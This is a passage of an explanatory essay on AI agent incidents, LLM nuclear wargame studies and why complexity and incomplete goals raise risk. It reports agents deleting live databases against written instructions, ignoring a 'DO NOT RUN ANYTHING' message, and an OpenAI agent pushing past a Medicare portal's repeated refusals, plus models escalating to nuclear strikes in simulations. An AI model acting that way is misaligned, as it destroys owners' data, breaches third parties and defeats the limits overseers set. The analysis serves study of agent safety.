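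Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the data was restored 30 minutes after the two men got in touch, which was roughly two days after the deletion. The data loss was temporary, but the rental firms had already spent a Saturday without their records.

### The token and the missing confirmation

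Crane complains that every Railway token in effect gave full control of an account. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Both descriptions can be true, because Railway let customers limit where a token worked, while Crane also wanted limits on what it could do there. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, as seems likely, a token limited to that service might still have been able to delete the live database.

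Railway did not require confirmation because many of the requests it receives come from scripts that run unattended, and the scripts' owners expect those requests to take effect at once. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but deletions made by programs took effect immediately. Railway has now extended the 48-hour period to programs.

Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would prevent a wrong deletion, but it would also hold up every legitimate script until somebody answered. A delay lets the scripts run and still protects the data if somebody notices the mistake in time, and Crane noticed within minutes.

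Abdelwahab is less convincing when he claims that the fixed set of tools in Railway's newer connection for AI agents makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That connection doesn't protect anyone if an agent can use another route, as PocketOS's agent did when it found a token in a file and sent its request by an older one.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane then asked the agent why it had made the deletion. In its reply, the agent quoted, in capitals, a rule against guessing, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It added that it had not checked, had not read Railway's documentation and had run a destructive command that nobody had requested. Crane published the reply as a confession, and it made headlines.

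The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model produces text that fits what came before, which by then included the task, the delete command and a question from the owner of the missing data. An apology that lists every broken rule is a likely reply to such a question, whatever led to the command. The model has no record of its earlier computation, only the log that a human could also read. A different model given the same log and question would probably write much the same confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot.

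A log could confirm whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, and Crane can confirm that he never asked for a deletion. The agent's statement that it guessed cannot be checked in these ways, because it describes what went on inside the model. That statement also appears to be the source of the idea that the agent mistook live storage for test storage. Abdelwahab suggests another explanation, that an agent may not distinguish between the two in practice.

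The confession also exaggerates the agent's disobedience. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. A sensible employee would see that the same caution applies to a database, but the rule does not mention databases. A better way to find the cause would be to run the same task many times, sometimes without access to the token and sometimes with the volume clearly labelled as live, and count the deletions.

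### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, before PocketOS lost its live database to an agent, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent then generated a message that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate test and live databases.

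In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let the tool make changes and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed the story and blamed user error, saying that access controls had given an engineer wider permissions than expected. It argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem, and said that the interruption had affected only a cost-tracking service in one region.

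Amazon explained how the deletion was possible, but not why the tool chose it. Engineers often have broad permissions too, but they rarely delete a working system to change it. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had an interest in blaming the permissions. In the PocketOS case, too, people had an interest in blaming others. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI", while Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Both incidents required a bad choice by the agent and a system that allowed it, so fixing either would have prevented the damage.

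### The Medicare portal

An agent can also do harm on systems that its operators do not own. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's description, reprinted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to answer such questions from published statistics.

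Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, operates the portal. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), the agent entered non-public parts of the portal. It retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics and wrote files to the server.

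*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site had repeatedly blocked the agent, which "didn't accept no for an answer". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that the breach appeared to be a significant escalation from earlier incidents. The portal held no individual medical or payment records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's data. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor". He was referring to the damage to this portal, and the same behaviour on a server full of patient records would have been far more serious.

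OpenAI may have encouraged the behaviour without meaning to. The company uses these research questions to train its models to find and interpret information. If the training rewarded correct answers regardless of how the model obtained them, the model could have learned to treat a blocked page as an obstacle to get around. The score in the boat-racing game encouraged unintended behaviour in the same way. This is only a plausible explanation, and testing it would require knowing how OpenAI graded the answers.

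### Twelve weeks without a warning

OpenAI did not notice the access when it happened. It began searching its old training and evaluation runs only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The search had found the Medicare incident by 12 August, according to the tabled documents, or by 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by emailing an address that the public uses to report security flaws. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office first heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

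Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned to inform people even with partial information.

OpenAI's report was inaccurate as well as late. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Its later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), as reprinted by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. For 30 days, from 12 August until its staff read the email, Services Australia did not know about a weakness that OpenAI had on record and that other intruders might have found.

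The government's own systems had missed the intrusion as well. Albanese asked investigators to find out why.

### Authorising a task and authorising its steps

Suppose a landlord lends a plumber a master key to fix a leak in one flat. The plumber knows without being told that he should not enter the other flats, and that he should call before knocking down a wall to reach a pipe. The landlord has approved the repair and relies on the plumber's judgement about the steps.

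An agent also chooses its own steps for a task, but the systems it works on usually check only its credentials. Railway's system could verify that the token was valid, but it had no way to check that Crane had created the token for managing web addresses or that nobody had asked for a deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the system handled the request as it would one from a routine script. In practice, a person who gives an agent a task therefore also lets it take any step its tokens and passwords allow, including many the person has never considered.

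| Case | Task | Step the agent chose | Limit that did not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Routine work on a test copy | Deleting the volume with the live database | Written rules for the agent |
| Replit | Building an application | Deleting a live database | An instruction to change nothing |
| Amazon | Changing a cloud service | Deleting and recreating the environment | Access controls that were too wide |
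| Medicare portal | Answering a question about health spending | Entering non-public parts of a government site | The portal's refusals |

Crane and Lemkin had both relied on written instructions. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory, and that limits must be enforced by access tokens and the systems that carry out commands. He cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug. Crane's examples show that instructions can fail, but not how often, because people rarely post about agents that left a database alone.

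Another weakness of forbidding particular steps is that someone has to think of each one in advance. The rule at PocketOS covered git, but the agent deleted storage. Listing what the agent may do is safer. A token that can only change web addresses cannot delete a database, even if nobody foresaw that an agent would try. However, the agent then has to stop whenever the job needs something that is not on the list, and people use agents largely because they can deal with the unexpected. Longer jobs make the problem worse because they have more steps and give small errors time to accumulate.

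Having a person approve every step would close the gap, but it would also remove much of the speed that makes an agent useful. Crane told Leib that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop", and wondered what happens when there is no human. He also said he would keep using AI every day.

In the Medicare case, a narrower token would not have helped, because the agent was not using access that OpenAI had given it. Crane was entitled to delete his own database, but nobody at OpenAI could have approved the agent's step, because the company had no authority over a government server. A grace period like Railway's would not have helped either, because copying a confidential file discloses it immediately, and this cannot be reversed the way a deletion can. OpenAI could control which sites the agent could reach and how closely someone watched it. Kwon promised more monitoring of models in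 training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

OpenAI said of the incident that its models "took actions we did not intend", which is fair but incomplete. No one there would have approved breaking into a health portal to answer a question about skin medicines. But the company chose to run an experimental model on the open internet without its usual safeguards, and in doing so it accepted some risk of misbehaviour.

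### Why incident counts give no failure rate

None of this shows how often agents fail. Calculating that would require knowing how many times agents failed and how many times they could have failed, and neither number is available.

Most known failures were easy to notice, or someone chose to reveal them. PocketOS's customers could see that it had lost its live data, and Crane's post about it drew more than 6.8 million views. When an agent only reads files, nothing goes missing, so a failure is harder to notice. At the Sydney hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government sites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

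Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and is still searching about 50 petabytes of records, going back to November 2025. The number of organisations informed may therefore rise for months even if no agent misbehaves again, because the search may uncover earlier incidents.

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page and the OECD register each have an entry for the PocketOS deletion, so adding the registers' totals would count it twice. The entries also differ on how serious the deletion was, since only the AI Incident Database mentions that Railway helped to recover the data.

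The number of opportunities to fail is even harder to establish. OpenAI says its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If 100 incidents came out of two billion runs, the rate would be one in 20 million. But most runs may never have encountered an access restriction. If only one run in 1,000 did, the same 100 incidents would have come from two million runs, a rate of one in 20,000. Neither rate would apply to a customer's coding agent, which has different safeguards and tasks, and often a password to the customer's own systems. The 100 is also a count of organisations, not runs, and one run could affect several.

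Australia plans to make companies report such incidents, which they can now keep private. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government accepted this and the other recommendations of its review in November 2026, and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Compulsory reporting would give a fuller count of the failures that companies detect, but would not count the runs that went well. The planned regulator would also test AI models independently, and tests can count both failures and successful runs. An evaluator could give an agent the same job 1,000 times on a copy of a real system and count the runs in which it deleted or entered something it should not have. This would give a failure rate for that job and that set of permissions only.

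## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Evidence about how language models behave in nuclear crises comes from wargames, in which players act as governments in an invented crisis. Evaluators cannot reproduce a real nuclear crisis the way they can copy a company's server to test an agent. There are also no real cases to study, because as far as the public record shows, no state has given a language model authority over nuclear weapons. Military planners used wargames long before AI. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

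In the newer games, language models replace the human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. A single model played all the countries in each game, according to Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. The possible moves ranged from messages and trade agreements to cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes, and the researchers scored each by how much it escalated the conflict. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful moves were still more common, but most of the models occasionally made violent or nuclear ones.

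*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that varied by model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they had to write out a discussion among the players or only state a team's moves.

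### Payne's 21 games

The most detailed study so far is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

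On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at nuclear levels, 60–70% of its actions went further than it had announced.

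The models chose from 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They saw a description of each move but not the number assigned to it, which was 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side with the higher number generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Moves at nuclear levels carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher.

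| Model | Games in which it made a move of 450 or more | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Press reports differed on the main result. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the crises, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the figure to signals and threats. Payne's paper uses it for both. Both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side made a move of 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, in 95% of games. But two of the moves above 450 are only threats, and Payne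 notes that strategic threats came before any nuclear use three times. The share of games with a nuclear strike may therefore be below 95%, though it was clearly high.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule raised its move from a final warning in one game and from a series of tactical strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the website LessWrong, takes its title from this two-to-one ratio.

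No model chose any of the eight moves that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest move the models made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the nuclear-level moves for which Payne could observe a response.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2's behavior differed the most between the two groups. It made a move of 450 or more in only one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It chose a limited nuclear strike, with the stated reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won.

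Such statements are weak evidence of why a model acted, as with the PocketOS agent's confession. Payne's are somewhat better, because the models had to write an assessment and a forecast before they chose a move. But the rules of the game could explain the strike without any appeal to the model's character. Let *p* be the chance that a nuclear strike on the last turn turns defeat into victory, *W* the value of winning and *C* the cost of having used nuclear weapons. A strike is worthwhile if

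*p* × *W* > *C*

If only territory counts and no turn is left for retaliation, *C* is close to zero and even a small chance of winning justifies a strike. A real leader might think using nuclear weapons would be 100 times as bad as losing the minerals. That leader would never strike, because *p*, the chance of winning, cannot be more than 1.

The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the models were told that an enemy nuclear attack was coming and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out war in that scenario. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the same scenario without an enforced deadline, which supports his view that the deadline mattered. A cleaner test would be to play each scenario many times, both with and without a deadline.

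### Later tests with other rules

Two studies from August 2026 tested GPT-5.2 and got almost opposite results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In 76 of its 151 scenarios, the model had to choose between recommending no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8–22%.

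Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country called Alpha in the last round of a game. Its opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching always won. GPT-5.2 launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on the language and on how well Alpha was doing, even when Alpha was already certain to win.

These results are compatible because the tasks were so different. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win and did not mention civilians, while Jensen and colleagues' scenarios awarded no points for winning. A launch rate therefore depends on the rules of the task as well as the model. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had read Rivera's and Payne's results and expected escalation in their own game between two nuclear powers. Their AI players carried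 out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, at least until the researchers raised the stakes.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's decisions as much as the rules do. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with Touchent's English prompt and in none with the Japanese version. The launch rate with the English prompt rose to 93% when an instruction to reason in English was added, and was 37% when the added instruction was to reason in Japanese. Most of the other models showed no such effect, largely because they launched in almost every run, whatever the language.

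In Jensen and colleagues' tests, sentences stressing a threat to the country's survival and raising the option of a nuclear strike had an effect of at most about eight percentage points. The choice of country mattered more. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

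Models can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had already found large inconsistencies in the free-form answers of five older models.

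### Do the games predict real behaviour?

Nobody dies in a wargame, so players have less reason for restraint. This is true of human players too, but Touchent found a problem specific to models. Several refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, and agreed to play only when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. The games may therefore exaggerate how willing a model would be to recommend a real strike. But the refusals are a weak safeguard, because a user could describe a real crisis as a game.

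Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) quotes Zhao, a scholar at Princeton, who suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. If he is right, a model might be no more careful when the stakes are real, and the games would be more realistic than they look. This is speculation, and the refusals are some evidence against it.

The models may also have been imitating stories. Payne based one leader on a young, Harvard-educated American president and the other on an unpredictable party boss of humble origins. A model trained on many books about the Cold War might simply imitate those characters. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style. He adds that models copying the real Cold War would have stopped short of nuclear use. This second point is weaker, because novels and strategic writing about the Cold War often include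 nuclear war.

Fiction could also make models more cautious. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing and films about nuclear weapons, including *Barefoot Gen* and *Godzilla*, may explain why some models are more restrained when they reason in Japanese. In the scenario where Alpha was already winning, 80% of Claude Sonnet's Japanese answers used moral language, compared with 43% of its English ones. Touchent could not inspect the training data, so this remains a guess. Even if stories explain the models' choices, those choices would matter, because a government using the same model would be relying on the same training.

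The lack of human comparisons is a more serious gap. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have not faced his scoring rules, and people who did might also use nuclear weapons on the last turn. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either, and they note that experts disagree so much that a fair baseline would need many experts. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts, but their game had no nuclear options. It is therefore too early to say that language models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

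### Advising and deciding

Payne's models made decisions for their countries, a role no government proposes to give them. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon for now. The department is concentrating on uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, both of which AI has supported in US operations in Iran.

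A leader can reject a model's advice, so a bad recommendation is much less dangerous than a bad decision. But inconsistent advice can cause trouble even among careful people. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers to the same question. If three aides each ask it once, the chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An aide who gets it may not know that the model would probably give a different answer if asked again. None of these studies measured whether such advice changes a human leader's decisions.

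The experiments can still disprove claims that a model is reliably restrained, because doing so does not require a realistic game or a human baseline. GPT-5.2 might have seemed safe from its open-ended games alone, but its games with deadlines showed that it was not. The experiments can also compare models under the same conditions and show how stable their answers are, but they cannot give the probability that a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the exact system an organisation plans to use, with its own prompts, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the model alone.

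### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some form of this commitment: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

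These promises cover the decision to launch, but not necessarily the information behind it. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch. A government could keep its promise and still act on a false automated warning like the one Stanislav Petrov doubted in 1983.

"Human control" can also mean very little. *Армагедон на автопилот*, a Bulgarian translation of Schwartz and Horowitz's article for War on the Rocks, describes the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the Soviet leadership, it could automatically pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking operator. A person would still make the final decision, but the country's leaders would not have chosen to consult that person.

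Schwartz and Horowitz also found, in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public, that Russian nuclear threats seemed more credible when an automated system would carry them out. An aggressor could therefore gain from giving up human control of its nuclear weapons, or from pretending to do so.

Attempts to turn the promises into firmer rules have made little progress. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a Russian outlet's account that should be read with caution, says that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. The nuclear-armed states objected that its language was vague, and none supported it. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts proposed that both governments ban AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking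 nuclear command systems. They also wanted a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same words for different levels of autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that neither government had officially endorsed the proposals.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear decisions. According to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*, the leaders promised in a joint declaration to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no timetable. The newspaper's list of their agreements does not mention AI.

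## Why more variables and more complex situations raise the risk

GPT-5.2 was far more restrained in Payne's open-ended nuclear games than in those with a deadline. A deadline is just one condition, and a real decision can depend on dozens. Complexity makes an unintended outcome more likely in at least four ways: some combinations of conditions never come up in testing, the system's goal leaves out things people value, parts that work well alone fail together, and small errors build up over a long task.

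### Combinations nobody has tested

A system's decision might depend on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether a sensor works and whether a message has arrived. These conditions can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. Testing every combination at a rate of one a minute, day and night, would take about two years. With 30 conditions, it would take about 2,000 years.

Nobody needs to try them all, because many combinations never occur and many others call for the same response. The unusual ones are the worry. Suppose that each of *n* conditions is unusual 1% of the time, and that they vary independently. The chance that two or more are unusual at once is

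1 − 0.99ⁿ − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

If each condition is independently unusual 1% of the time, the chance that at least two are unusual at once is 1.7% with 20 conditions and 26.4% with 100. But 100 conditions form 4,950 pairs, and both conditions in any particular pair are unusual in only one of every 10,000 situations on average. Testers will therefore see many unusual combinations, and the system will still encounter new ones after testing ends.

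Unusual conditions also tend to occur together. Suppose that on one day in 20, each of the 20 conditions has a 20% chance of being unusual, and on other days none of them is. Each condition is still unusual 1% of the time overall, but two or more are now unusual at once in 4.7% of situations. Five or more are unusual in 1.9% of situations, compared with about one in 730,000 if the conditions were independent. The RAF Tornado met several unusual conditions together in the first days of a war, when its IFF failed near a battery that lacked both the backup code and its communications equipment.

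A long run without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 1,000 runs of an agent without a wrong deletion rule out only rates above about three in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, if two conditions each occur independently in one trial in a hundred, it takes about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing them together.

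The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that proving reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The larger figures arise because small improvements are hard to distinguish from luck. Over 1.6 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 16 deaths and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 13, but chance alone could easily change either number by four.

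Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to drive far enough without a fatality to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. A company can therefore get this proof quickly only by putting thousands of unproven cars on public roads. Waymo's peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. Even if nobody had died in that distance, the rule of three would only put the death rate below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, roughly five times the human rate.

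In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, safety engineer Bishop (2016) replied that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are so much more common that about a million miles of driving would be enough, or 10,000 miles for each of 100 cars. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. That argument is good for people inside the car but weaker for pedestrians. A crash count also would not have shown what Cruise's robotaxi would do after a collision.

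The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble future use and that the system stays the same. Waymo's school bus fault followed a software release in August 2025, so the miles driven before then were poor evidence about that fault.

### Values missing from the goal

A system can pass every test and still do harm if the tests and the system share an incomplete goal. Suppose a city has 100 units of money to divide among ten services, and each service produces value equal to the square root of the money it receives, so the first unit does more good than the tenth. An even split gives each service 10 units, for a total value of 10 × √10 ≈ 31.6.

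Suppose a machine now sets the budget, using a proxy objective that counts only two of the services. The even split scores 2 × √10 = 6.3. The machine can raise the score by moving money to those two services from the other eight, up to a maximum of 2 × √50 = 14.1 when the two have 50 units each. The other eight then have nothing, so the true value has fallen from 31.6 to 14.1.

The damage may not show at first. The next table starts from a budget that neglected the two counted services, giving them one unit each. The machine divides the money evenly within each group.

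| Units for the two counted services | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 31.6 |
| 40 | 8.9 | 30.9 |
| 60 | 11.0 | 28.8 |
| 80 | 12.6 | 25.3 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

An official who checked on the machine at 20 units would find that it had improved the city. The last 20 units add only 1.5 to its score and destroy 11.2 of true value. So a weak optimiser, or one stopped early, may do good while pursuing a goal that would be ruinous if a stronger optimiser pursued it.

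The loss also grows with the number of things people care about. A machine that counts *J* services out of *L* and maximizes its score keeps √(*J*/*L*) of the best possible value. If it counts two services, it keeps 71% of that value when there are four in total, 45% when there are ten, and 14% when there are 100.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model has *L* attributes of the world, and people always prefer more of each. The machine's score depends on fewer than *L* of them and always rises with more of any it counts. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The machine keeps raising its score as long as it can.

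The result depends on the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least some amount *u* to people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require this set to be compact for every *u*, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. They also require that at least one uncounted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the machine will eventually drive the true value down to any given level, however low, whichever attributes it counts and whatever method it uses. If the set is not compact, some incomplete goals avoid this guaranteed collapse.

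The compactness condition holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value per unit of resources than the last, and values and costs add up across attributes. The city budget is like this, except that spending on a service cannot fall below zero, so the loss there stops at 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends online content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they leave well-being out of the goal they write down. In their simulation, the true value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point, whichever two attributes the goal counts.

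The theorem is about machines that optimise without limit, which no real system does. It hardly applies to Robodebt, whose software followed a fixed formula and did not look for new ways to raise a score. The selling program in the Flash Crash is a closer match because it targeted a share of trading volume without regard to price. The theorem matters most for systems that learn or plan, because they find ways to score well that nobody anticipated.

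Adding the missing values to the list may not be enough, because the weights can also be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses goals that include a small reward for a step towards the real aim. In an invented example, a machine earns 1,000 points each time it reaches the aim, which takes 100 turns, so it averages 10 points a turn. If it also earns 50 points for every turn it spends at a halfway stage, it will score more by staying there and never reaching the aim.

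Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The machine could keep everything its score leaves out constant, so that any rise in the score would be a real gain, but this is hard to ensure when those things are many and nobody has listed them. Alternatively, people could revise the goal as the world changes. The two researchers prove that this works for small changes, as long as the machine wastes nothing and people always have it count whatever an extra unit of resources would currently improve most. In the table, people would have it count the two neglected services until each reaches 10 units, and then stop or choose new ones.

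Revising a machine's goal works only if people can react before the machine has changed the world much, and in the Flash Crash they had only minutes to do so.

### Parts that fail together

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that he distinguished accidents in which a component fails from "system accidents", in which several failures interact in ways the designers had not anticipated. Each failure may be trivial and have a backup. Perrow attributed these accidents to the structure of the system.

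Perrow thought two properties made "normal accidents" likely. One is interactive complexity, which means that the parts of a system can affect one another in unfamiliar or invisible ways. The other is tight coupling, or a lack of slack. By "normal" he meant that a system with both properties will eventually have such an accident, however well people run it, not that these accidents are frequent.

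A more complex system has more interactions that its designers can miss. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950. If each pair independently has a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous interaction that the designers missed, the chance of at least one in the system is 4.4% with 10 parts and 99.3% with 100. An engineer who spent half an hour on each of the 4,950 pairs would need more than a year of full-time work, and that would not cover interactions among groups of three.

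Coupling determines how far a failure spreads. Suppose that each part has links to *k* others, and that a failure crosses each link with probability *q* before anyone can step in. One failure then causes *r* = *k* × *q* more on average, and each of those causes *r* more. If there are plenty of parts left to fail, the expected total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

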